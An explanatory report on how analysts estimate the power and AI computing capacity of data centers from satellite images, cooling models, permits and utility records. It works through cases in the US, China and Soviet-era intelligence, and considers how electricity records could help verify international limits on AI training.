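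The cooling model turns the images into megawatts. Epoch AI fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that it can predict a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the same equipment has to remove.

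If a company has disclosed the number and type of its chips, Epoch AI can calculate IT power from them instead, and it trusts that result more. Otherwise, it uses its chip model to estimate the number of chips from IT power, as in the first section.

| Source | What it can establish | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, buildings, outdoor equipment, stages of construction | Power, date of first operation |
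| Air permits | Applicant, planned number and rating of generators | Peak demand, how much equipment the owner will install |
| Building filings | Planned work and its due date | Actual completion |
| Company statements | Owner or tenant, if the company names them | Capacity and timetable |
| Cooling model | Approximate cooling capacity | IT power |
| Owner's chip purchases | Chips the owner had available | Type and number of chips at the site |

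Company statements need checking even when they describe finished work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. The developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an analyst who took the announcement literally would have overestimated the project's progress by months.

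### Six estimates for a building in Abilene

Stargate Abilene is an eight-building campus in Texas. Crusoe developed it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI collected six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. Some of the six came from direct reports of capacity and others from the cooling and chip models, but Epoch AI does not list them individually in its methodology.

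Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* cites a Crusoe report, an air permit application, and a profile of the project by the construction company Mortenson. These records, the announcement of the campus's second phase (Crusoe, 2025), and permit figures from Cleanview suggest six likely kinds of evidence. The last column shows each figure converted to facility power, though Epoch AI may have converted them differently.

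| Evidence | Figure | MW per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's total for the campus | 1.2 GW for eight buildings | 150 |
| Crusoe's IT power figure | 103 MW per building | 144 |
| Crusoe's number of chips | Up to 50,000 per building | 147 |
| Substations | 200 MW and 1 GW | 150 |
| Gas turbines | 360 MW | 180, if they serve two buildings |
| Chillers | Rows of units with 24 fans each | Depends on the cooling model |

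The second and third rows use a peak PUE of 1.4. The third also uses the first section's figure for the power of a Blackwell chip and its share of the server. Crusoe's announcement refers to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" in each building, but an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips. Taken literally, that would be 3.6 million chips using about 7.5 GW in a single building. Epoch AI assumes the number refers to individual chips.

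All five calculated values fall within Epoch AI's range, but they are not independent. The campus total, IT power and number of chips all come from Crusoe and describe the same design, so if Crusoe had overstated its plans, all three would be too high. The substations add some evidence because a 1 GW substation is expensive to build, but their size reflects how much power the developer expected to need, which also depends on the design.

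The turbine-based estimate of power per building depends on how many buildings the turbines serve. Epoch AI links the permit application to the first two buildings, so it divides 360 MW by two to get 180 MW each. Dividing by all eight buildings would give 45 MW each.

The chillers provide the most independent evidence, because Epoch AI can count them without relying on Crusoe and estimate their capacity from other products' specifications. The estimates still share some assumptions, such as the peak PUE that several use to convert IT power to facility power. *Powering progress* (Chan, 2025) gives Crusoe's target PUE as 1.2 to 1.3. At that PUE, a building with 103 MW of IT power would draw 124 to 134 MW, less than in any of Epoch AI's six estimates. But the target may be an annual average rather than a peak, so it doesn't show that 147 MW is wrong.

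The six estimates therefore rest on roughly three separate sources: Crusoe's design, the turbine permit and the chillers. Their agreement makes a figure near 150 MW credible, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent measurements would be. The choice within the range also matters, because the estimate of 147 MW would be 23% too low if the true figure were 190 MW.

### How well the cooling model performs

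In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained a site's true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. At one building in Google's Omaha data center, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The standard conversion of 4,396 watts for every three gallons per minute gives 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the estimate.

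This test confirms that the model can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from its fans, but it doesn't test the conversion to IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power per building, and applying the cooling formula to 210.5 MW would give more than twice that. Google may have installed spare towers or allowed for future chips, or the 79 MW figure may be too low. An analyst who assumed that the computers needed all the cooling capacity could greatly overestimate their number.

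Where a site's cooling capacity was unknown, Epoch AI compared the model's predictions with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The predictions were 77% to 118% of those values. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to reduce its errors on the same data, so its errors at new sites could be larger. Reference values that are themselves estimates are also uncertain.

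Epoch AI says that, in general, 80% of its IT power estimates are correct to within a factor of 1.4, which gives a range of about 71 to 140 MW for an estimate of 100 MW. About 20 of the 99 sites in the database would therefore fall outside their ranges. Random errors would partly cancel out in a national total, but a shared error, such as a wrong assumption about one company's cooling design, would not.

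The cooling equipment also limits accuracy. Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's prediction, depending on operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice when it identified the equipment correctly.

### The 1.5 GW mistake at Fairwater

Analysts can get a wrong power estimate if they misidentify a data center's cooling system. For Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers.

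Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes hot water flowing to cooling fins on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool it before it returns to the chips. In an evaporative tower, some of the water evaporates and carries away extra heat, so the tower can remove more heat with a fan of the same size. Both systems can look like rows of large fans in an image from directly above.

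Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the site's operating capacity at 369 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 443 MW of facility power, less than a third of the original result. The revised estimate relies on company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips, and its listed methods no longer include the cooling model. For the related site near Atlanta, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* still lists the cooling model but adds drone images, which can help identify equipment that is hard to recognize from above.

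The Wisconsin error was easy to notice because the result was implausible. A smaller mistake, such as estimating 200 MW for a 100 MW building, could go unnoticed if the analyst had no permit or chip count to compare it with. Epoch AI's cooling model also can't estimate the capacity of some standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious outdoor fans, although they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

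### When a utility record can improve the estimate

The Federation of American Scientists also examined xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The published expected capacity of 300 MW was within that range, but the highest estimate was two and a half times the lowest.

Records from the local utility, MLGW, gave a narrower figure for the grid supply. In July 2024 MLGW marked two substations on a satellite image, one with a capacity of 8 MW and the other planned for 150 MW. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation about the same size as the second. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which agrees with MLGW's announcement of a second 150 MW supply for the site.

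MLGW had made its announcement months before the image, so this was not a blind test. The sources still complement each other, since the utility record gave the capacity and the image showed that the equipment was in place. Neither could establish the site's total demand, because xAI also had its own turbines.

The federation's assessment is not entirely independent of Epoch AI, because its author had worked on the database. It still concludes that cooling measurements can only approximate a site's capacity and can't show how much energy the site uses. Images don't show how fast the fans are turning, for example.

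### Forecasts are less reliable than current estimates

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Abilene would reach 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. By September 10, Oracle had delivered six buildings with a combined IT power of 618 MW, or about 865 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings, which would take the campus above 1 GW, started operating around November 1.

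The forecast for Wisconsin has changed more. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027, but it now expects the site to reach full projected capacity in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* reports that workers prepared the ground for one design, then regraded it for a new one with nine buildings. An image of cleared land is good evidence that construction has started, but the owner can still change what it builds there.

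### Why the coverage figures differ

Epoch AI's estimate dated December 3, 2026 is that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so between 21% and 70% of that capacity could be missing. The estimate compares the computing capacity at sites in the database with an estimate of chips sold worldwide, and uncertainty in either figure can widen the interval.

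*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, gives a much lower figure, stating that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing 15% of 20.2 million AI chips. The 15% matches Epoch AI's launch announcement from November 2025, when the database contained 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide.

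The 20.2 million figure appears in a later Epoch AI analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, which compares 5.2 million H100-equivalents operating at known sites on March 31, 2026, with 20.2 million sold through 2025, or 26%. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore seem to have combined an old percentage with a newer total. By September, Epoch AI had expanded the database to 86 sites and an estimated 44%.

The missing computing capacity may not be secret, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest ones. Many data centers below 100 MW could together account for a significant share of the missing capacity. Coverage is probably better for the very largest sites, since according to *Largest AI Data Center* it is unlikely that many bigger ones remain undiscovered.

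Databases can also rank sites differently, even when their measurements agree, because they define a site differently. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compares Epoch AI with SemiAnalysis, a research company that says it tracks 5,000 facilities. Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis also ranks groups of linked campuses as single supercomputers, whereas Epoch AI usually counts buildings as one site only if they are less than 10 km apart.

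### Can software find data centers automatically?

Epoch AI usually has a lead before it searches an area. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to detect data centers in satellite images, which could in principle help find sites that nobody has reported. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier detected every sampled data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

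The paper does not give the number of sites above 10 MW, so the 100% detection rate is hard to interpret. If the sample had included ten such sites, a classifier that misses as many as 26% of them would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of finding all ten. With 100 sites, a classifier would need a miss rate of only 3% to have the same chance of finding them all. The four failures are also weak evidence that the classifier cannot find small sites at all, since one that detects half of them would have about a 1 in 16 chance of missing all four.

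The result also doesn't establish a sharp limit at 10 MW. The largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 MW, so the sample contains no evidence about sites between that size and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten give a physical reason why smaller sites should be harder to detect. A data center of about 10 MW needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building, while a 1 MW data center can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels.

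They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions in the first section, a facility of that size could run about 5,300 H100s, or enough Blackwell chips to equal about 9,300 H100s. In 90 days it could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is less than a recent frontier run, but still a large amount of training for a building near the limit of what the classifier has reliably found.

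To be useful in a search, a classifier must also reject warehouses, factories and ordinary data centers, or analysts will spend most of their time checking false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can consistently find even large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Concealment would make them even harder to find.

### Unknown tenants and chips

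In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to determine from above how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much electricity they use. Epoch AI's later work weakens this argument for power capacity, but the argument remains persuasive for chips, actual power consumption and identifying who uses a site.

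An earlier version of Epoch AI's database lists a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites but a user for only 71. Some of those names are guesses, which Epoch AI labels "likely" or "speculative". For example, it lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but labels this "speculative".

A building can also change tenants without looking any different. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI canceled plans to expand at Abilene, and that Microsoft later agreed to take the capacity. An analyst who attributed the whole campus to OpenAI because it used the first buildings would have been wrong about the expansion.

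Chip types can be uncertain even at well-documented sites. Epoch AI estimates that some later buildings at Abilene contain Nvidia's B300 chips, partly because these buildings have slightly larger chillers than the first ones. Rising B300 sales at the time support this. Epoch AI classifies both the type and number of those chips as estimates, not company disclosures.

This limits how far analysts can use the models to check each other. If a company independently reports its chip count, an analyst can compare the power those chips need with the cooling estimate. But if the analyst derived the chip count from the cooling estimate, the two power figures can agree even when both are wrong.

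### Finished buildings that are not yet running

On March 24, 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete, and the completion date given for Building 4 in a regulatory filing had passed. But Epoch AI noticed fewer cars parked there than at the first two buildings and concluded that Buildings 3 and 4 might still be starting up. On April 22, Oracle announced that 200 MW was operational at the campus, which is about the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI eventually dated the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23.

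Relying on the March image alone would have doubled the estimate of the site's operating IT power, from 206 to 412 MW, two months too early. Missing chips, unfinished equipment tests or a lack of power could have caused the delay. An image can't show which, unless necessary outdoor equipment is visibly incomplete.

The first substation could supply 200 MW, but two buildings with a facility power of 144 MW each could need 288 MW at peak. They therefore had to draw additional power from the gas turbines or run below their maximum until the 1 GW substation was ready. The larger substation was close to completion in January, but this doesn't establish when it was energized. A record of approval to energize it would be much better evidence of that date than another photograph.

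Even in an operating building, the chips may be idle. Cleanview, citing reporting by The Information, writes that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Satellite images would have shown the same capacity throughout those outages.

The latest capacity figure for Abilene also depends on an estimated start date. Epoch AI counts Buildings 7 and 8 as operational from November 1, although Oracle gave no date for them in September. In March, Building 8 looked about as complete as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 began operating seven months later, in April, and added seven months to the March date. But its own timeline lists a late May start for Building 3, so the same method would give late November for Building 8. The two buildings account for 206 of the 824 MW that Epoch AI lists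 as current IT power.

Thermal images could help test such estimates. Epoch AI already uses some taken by drones, and HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. Heat from the cooling equipment would be good evidence that a building was running, but a single image would not show how much power it used over the following weeks.

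## States that do not publish their records

American law requires many of the disclosures that analysts use, such as utility filings and air permits. China also reviews the electricity use of new data centers, but outsiders see only part of the paperwork. The Soviet Union left its nuclear plants off published maps. Investigators have still estimated power use in China and the Soviet Union, with varying success.

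### Measuring Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, had publicly announced the Horinger data center, near the regional capital Hohhot, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Land clearing began after an official ceremony in October 2023. Epoch AI therefore knew roughly where to look, but wanted to find out how much computing the site held. It published its answer in November 2026. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a condensed account.

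The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The North zone buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have roofs crowded with cooling equipment, and Epoch AI's cooling model put their combined IT power at 286 MW.

A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers also looked for signs of operation. One image shows what appears to be condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. Others show colored "ghosts" around the fans. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different position in each color. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the resulting timeline, with running totals for the site:

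| Building | Start of operation | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | Moving fans |
| 4 | By May 2026 | 87 | 41,000 | Moving fans, parked cars |
| 5 | By August 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | Moving fans |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | 216 | 104,000 | Local government notice, plus three months |
| 6 | February 2028 (estimate) | 351 | 141,000 | Construction times of similar buildings |

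Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of the first four buildings by 76%, the reported share of racks in use, which lowers their total in this table from 286 MW to 216 MW. That share covers the whole Horinger New Area, including other companies' data centers. If Huawei's AI buildings are full, the three now running have about 224 MW of IT power instead of 170 MW.

As cross-checks on the power estimate, Xataka reports a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. It doesn't specify whether these figures are equipment ratings or have already been converted to IT power. If they are estimates of IT power, the substation figure is 6% above the cooling model's 286 MW and the generator figure is 20% below it. If they are ratings, the substation couldn't supply 286 MW of IT power even at a peak PUE of 1.2, but it could barely supply 216 MW at 1.4. Either way, the site is in the hundreds of megawatts.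 Chinese substations are often inside buildings, according to Epoch AI, so this one is harder to check from above than an American one.

### How sure is the estimate of Horinger's chips?

Huawei documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which suggests that much of it is specialized for AI. Epoch AI estimated which chips are in the racks from its figures for Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has roughly 0.76 times the computing speed of an H100, and the two types together are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

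The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000. The upper end is as high as the central projection for 2028, when two more buildings should be running. The power estimate alone would be less uncertain, since Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 gives a range of 121 to 238 MW.

Cottier and Bye checked their result against total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have needed about 11% of them. That makes the estimate plausible, but the researchers had already used the same sales data to decide which chips to assign to the site. An independent check would need a delivery record, a contract or a photograph from inside.

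The estimates depend heavily on the type of chip. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 170 MW of IT power would support about 205,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the estimate for Horinger. Huawei owns Horinger, so its own chips are by far the best guess there. But at another site in the region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips as only "possibly" ByteDance's. It estimates that 221 MW of IT power there supports 123,000 H100-equivalents, also assuming 910C chips. With Blackwell chips, the site's roof and power line would look the same, but the number would be about 267,000.

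Newer chips don't always provide more computing per watt, either. Building 6 will reportedly use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI projects that it would add 63% to the campus's IT power but only 36% to its computing capacity, measured by peak 8-bit speed. An analyst who applied the American trend, in which computing per watt doubles about every 23 months, would greatly overestimate the growth in Horinger's computing capacity.

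A finished building is also weaker evidence of computing in China than in the United States because AI chips are harder to obtain in China. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory placed close to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. A Chinese developer may have electricity and cooling ready long before it has chips to fill the racks.

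### What Chinese project records contain

The only official project record in Epoch AI's timeline is a local government announcement about Building 2. According to the announcement, the developer completed an acceptance filing around September 23, 2026, which brought the building closer to operation. Epoch AI added three months for installing servers. The record gave a date for the end of construction but no power capacity, which still had to be estimated from the building's roof.

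Other Chinese records do cover electricity. A company that wants to build a data center normally starts with an investment filing. A 2016 State Council regulation requires the filing to include the company's name and the project's location, scale and total investment. For most private projects, the company is only notifying the local authorities. The filing shows that the company has declared a plan, much as a connection request does in Texas, but the government may not have checked whether the plan is realistic.

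The energy-conservation review is more useful. Under rules revised in 2023 by China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, a company must submit a report on a project's expected energy use and efficiency before construction. A 2025 revision added an assessment of carbon emissions. The 2023 rules exempted projects that would use less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and less than 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent of energy in total. The electricity limit averages out to only 0.57 MW, so the review covers far smaller sites than American large-load rules do.

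Chinese reviews usually give energy per year, whereas American grid records give peak power. Suppose an approval allows a data center 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year:

1,000,000 MWh / 8,760 hours = 114 MW on average

If the site's average demand is 60–80% of its peak, the peak is between 143 and 190 MW.

The units can cause a larger error. Chinese documents often convert electricity to tonnes of coal equivalent, using one of two conversions. One counts only the energy in the electricity itself, about 0.123 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour. The other counts the coal a power plant would burn to generate it, about 0.3 kilograms. An approval for 100,000 tonnes a year means an average of 93 MW under the first conversion and 38 MW under the second. An analyst has to find out which conversion the document uses before estimating anything else.

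Some provincial agencies publish their decisions on individual data centers, sometimes with annual electricity use and a maximum PUE, but the full report generally stays with the agency and the company. Others post little more than the project's name. No procedure resembles a contested American utility case, in which opponents can demand the calculations behind a figure. Agencies can also remove pages, so investigators have reason to save copies, and a missing decision is poor evidence that no project exists.

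### Bloomberg's search for Nvidia chips in Xinjiang

In July 2025 Bloomberg used records of this sort to investigate data centers planned in China's western deserts, starting with the companies' investment plans. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that the companies said in these plans that they aimed to obtain Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The United States had restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022.

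RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* describes a review of investment approvals, tenders and company filings. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 projects that planned to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in total. By June 2025, at least seven projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services.

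Most of the planned chips were for one compound in Xinjiang's Yiwu County. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts the compound's share at about 80,500 chips. On the first section's assumptions, that many H100s could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than four times Ostrovsky's figure for recent frontier runs. The plans were therefore important if the companies could carry them out.

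The following table converts the chip figures to facility power, assuming that every chip is an H100 and that peak PUE is 1.3.

| Chips | Number | Status | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 projects | 115,000 | Planned | 217 |
| Yiwu County compound | 80,500 | Planned | 152 |
| Nyocor, all phases | 5,000 | Planned | 9.5 |
| Nyocor, first phase | 2,000 | Planned | 3.8 |
| Restricted chips in all of China | 25,000 | US officials' estimate | 47 |

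A project in the records may be small, even when its developer is large. Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, is one of the larger developers, but its first phase is a 3.8 MW data center, which could be an ordinary commercial building. Thirty-nine data centers of that size would need less power than the Yiwu compound alone.

The last row comes closest to an independent check. Invezz's *China's AI gamble* (2025) reports that US officials believed China had only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips, less than a quarter of the number planned for the desert projects. It also reports little evidence of a black market that could deliver more than 100,000 to one region. The officials' figure is an estimate of smuggled goods, which nobody can count directly, so it could be far off, but the gap is wide enough to make the plans doubtful.

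The documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips, according to The Decoder. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, considered smuggling an established fact, while Nvidia's chief executive denied there was evidence of it. Even if Kessler was right, smuggling into China would not show that chips had reached Yiwu. One operator claimed to be running DeepSeek's latest model on advanced hardware, but Invezz found the details unclear. A company can run a finished model on far fewer chips than it would need to train one, so even a true claim would be little evidence for the 80,500 chips.

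The reported funding is another reason for doubt. Asia Business Daily reports that an employee of a large investment firm in the area said the firm would invest about 5 billion yuan, or roughly $700 million, in 2025 and 2026. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, this would buy a site with about 13,000 H100s, a sixth of the Yiwu total. Other investors could supply the rest, and Chinese construction is probably cheaper, but black-market chips would cost more.

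Bloomberg's inquiry is strong evidence that developers planned these data centers and that officials approved them. Construction and tenders are evidence that at least seven projects exist. None of this establishes that the restricted chips were there. Some analysts suggested that many of the projects were meant more to show support for Beijing's AI goals than to provide computing. A local government and a developer can both benefit from announcing a large project long before they can equip it.

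Better power records would have narrowed the possibilities without identifying the chips. Demand of 4 MW at the Yiwu compound would have ruled out 80,500 working H100s. Demand of 150 MW would have fit either those H100s or about 78,000 Ascend 910C chips, if each Ascend chip needed the same power as at Horinger. The Ascend chips would provide about a quarter less computing. Only evidence from inside the buildings or the supply chain could distinguish the two.

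The type of chip has to be established from evidence about each project. C4ADS (2026), a later report by a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also examined computing in Xinjiang. In its case study of vocational schools, the documents specified chips below the threshold for US export controls. It would therefore be wrong to assume from Bloomberg's findings that all new computing in the region relied on restricted chips.

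### The photograph of a Soviet dispatch board

The CIA faced a similar problem in the 1950s, with less help from the Soviet state. Several Soviet nuclear plants, including a plutonium complex near Kyshtym and a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, were in the Urals, an industrial region with a large shared power grid. Knowing how much electricity the plants received would help analysts estimate how much bomb material they could produce.

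Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the CIA, tells the story in *The Decryption of a Picture*, a 1967 article in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In 1958, Charles Reeves, an electrical engineer from Boston Edison, found the first clue in the Soviet magazine *Ogonek*. It was a photograph of the Sverdlovsk control room for the Urals grid. A board behind the dispatchers showed a diagram of the power stations, substations and lines.

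Reeves had to work out from the picture which symbol stood for which installation and how much power the lines could carry. He compared the board with Soviet newspapers and technical journals, other photographs, reports by visiting delegations, and the recollections of returned prisoners of war. The Soviet publications were useful because they celebrated new power stations and transmission lines. Censors removed references to the nuclear plants, but a line that ended at no known town or factory could be a clue to one.

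Once an analyst knows the layout of a grid, the power reaching an unidentified customer is what remains after subtracting everyone else:

Power to the plant = local generation + power arriving from elsewhere − other demand − losses

The accuracy of this subtraction depends on how large the plant is compared with the district's other demand. If a district has 1,600 MW available, and other customers and losses account for 600 MW, give or take 100 MW, then the plant receives 1,000 MW, give or take 10%. If the plant received only 100 MW, the same error would be as large as its entire supply.

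A U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed sites in the Urals in July 1959, which gave the CIA a check that didn't depend on Soviet publications. Photographs like these can confirm an analyst's map of plants, substations and lines, but they can't show how much current is flowing, so errors in the estimates of output and of other customers' demand would remain. Estimating enriched uranium production from electricity use adds a further error, because Soviet equipment could have been more or less efficient than the American plants that analysts knew.

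Subtraction would work poorly for most AI sites. With 170 MW of IT power and an assumed peak PUE of 1.3, Horinger could use at most 1.9 TWh a year. Inner Mongolia uses more than 400 TWh, so the campus accounts for less than half a percent. A small error in estimating the electricity used by the region's smelters and chemical plants would hide it. Reeves's method is more promising for a single substation, where an analyst can identify the few other customers.

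### Why enrichment was easier to recognize than AI

The plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules with the lighter isotope, uranium-235, pass through slightly more often. Each barrier enriches the gas so little that a plant has to repeat the step thousands of times, with the compressors running day and night. Such a plant therefore draws heavy and nearly constant power, like a data center.

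Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which reflect both the amount of uranium and how far the plant enriches it. A mature diffusion plant needs roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, so 100 MW for a year provides about 365,000 SWU. Starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, the plant could make either of these:

| Product | SWU per kilogram | Annual output from 100 MW |
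|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 90%, suitable for weapons | 193 | 1.9 tonnes |
| Uranium enriched to 4%, suitable for power reactors | 5.3 | 69 tonnes |

Even for a Soviet enrichment plant, analysts could use electricity only to limit how much of each possible product the plant could make, not to identify which one it made. But every possible product was enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union wanted mainly for weapons in the 1950s. A data center's total power use leaves much more uncertain, because the same megawatts can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions, run scientific simulations or store video.

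Diffusion plants were also harder to confuse with other sites. The Urals had aluminum smelters, which use power in a similar way, but these appeared in journals and on maps. Heavy transmission lines to a secret town suggested a military purpose. A large data center usually stands openly in an industrial park, as Horinger does, and its presence doesn't suggest that anything unusual is happening inside.

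From the 1960s the Soviet Union also began replacing diffusion with gas centrifuges, which need around 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, about 2% of what diffusion needs. An analyst who saw 10 MW flowing to a centrifuge plant and assumed it used diffusion would have underestimated its output by a factor of nearly 50. An analyst who doesn't know which chips an AI site uses faces the same problem, although AI chips have not improved that abruptly from one generation to the next.

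## Using electricity records to verify limits on AI training

The analysts who studied Horinger and the Urals had little or no help from the governments concerned. An international agreement to limit AI training could give governments more access to each other's sites and records. Several proposals for such an agreement include a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer may not train a model or may do so only under supervision. Governments would need a way to check that others were complying.

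Verifying limits on AI training involves confirming what a government has declared about a site, finding undeclared sites, and establishing what ran on the chips. Baker and colleagues, who divide the problem similarly, argue that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. Electricity records are most useful for confirming declared sites and least useful for establishing what ran there.

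### Checking a declared site

Suppose a government declares that the 100 MW site from the first section holds 53,000 H100s. Meter readings of 60 to 80 MW would fit that declaration. A reading of 150 MW would mean that the site has equipment the government did not declare. A service agreement for 300 MW would only be a reason to ask about expansion plans.

A site's total energy use can be too low for a training run of a given size. On the assumptions of the worked example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 760 MWh, which is less than what 100 American homes use in a year. With Blackwell chips and the other favorable assumptions, it uses about 280 MWh. A site that used less than 280 MWh in total, including any power it generated itself, almost certainly didn't complete such a run. Using more doesn't show that a site did, because a 100 MW site at full power uses 280 MWh in under three hours on any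 workload.

Small errors in measuring power matter when the limit on training compute is low. If inspectors know a 100 MW site's demand only to within 5%, the uncertainty is 5 MW, enough to run about 2,700 H100s. Those chips could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. The meter reading would also stay the same if the operator replaced the H100s with faster Blackwell chips. Inspectors therefore have to see the chips, and check again after any major delivery.

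### Establishing what ran there

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that large-scale power data can help reveal undisclosed data centers but show very little about their computations. Meters that take more frequent readings might show more, though the facility-level tests described earlier were simulations.

Baker and colleagues propose a method they call compute accounting, which uses power data to help detect undeclared computing. The operator declares every large job, and a group of computers that both sides trust reruns samples to check the declarations. Sensors attached to the chips, such as power meters, provide an estimate of the total amount of computing. If the declared jobs add up to much less than that estimate, the operator has to explain the difference.

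The method needs sensors inside the data center, so a utility's records can't replace them. It also detects large violations better than small ones. If the declared jobs accounted for 90% of the computation the 100 MW site could do in 90 days, the other 10% would be 2.85 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for 28 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. They also expect that states could get around the sensors until researchers solve several technical problems.

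### How the proposals would use electricity records

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, five of which include monitoring power consumption. The proposals differ on how far such monitoring can be relied on.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include energy monitoring among national technical means, the methods a government can use without the other side's permission. They suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. They favor this mainly because energy use can be converted into an estimate of computation. They acknowledge that rough measurements may catch only large violations.

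Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent in which economists compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were too high. That method tests a national total, in which a single data center would be too small to detect, just as Horinger would be in Inner Mongolia's total.

Whether energy monitoring belongs among national technical means is also debatable. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as a method that needs cooperation from utilities. The answer depends on the type of record. A satellite can photograph a transmission line without anyone's permission, but a foreign government would normally need help or espionage to get meter readings.

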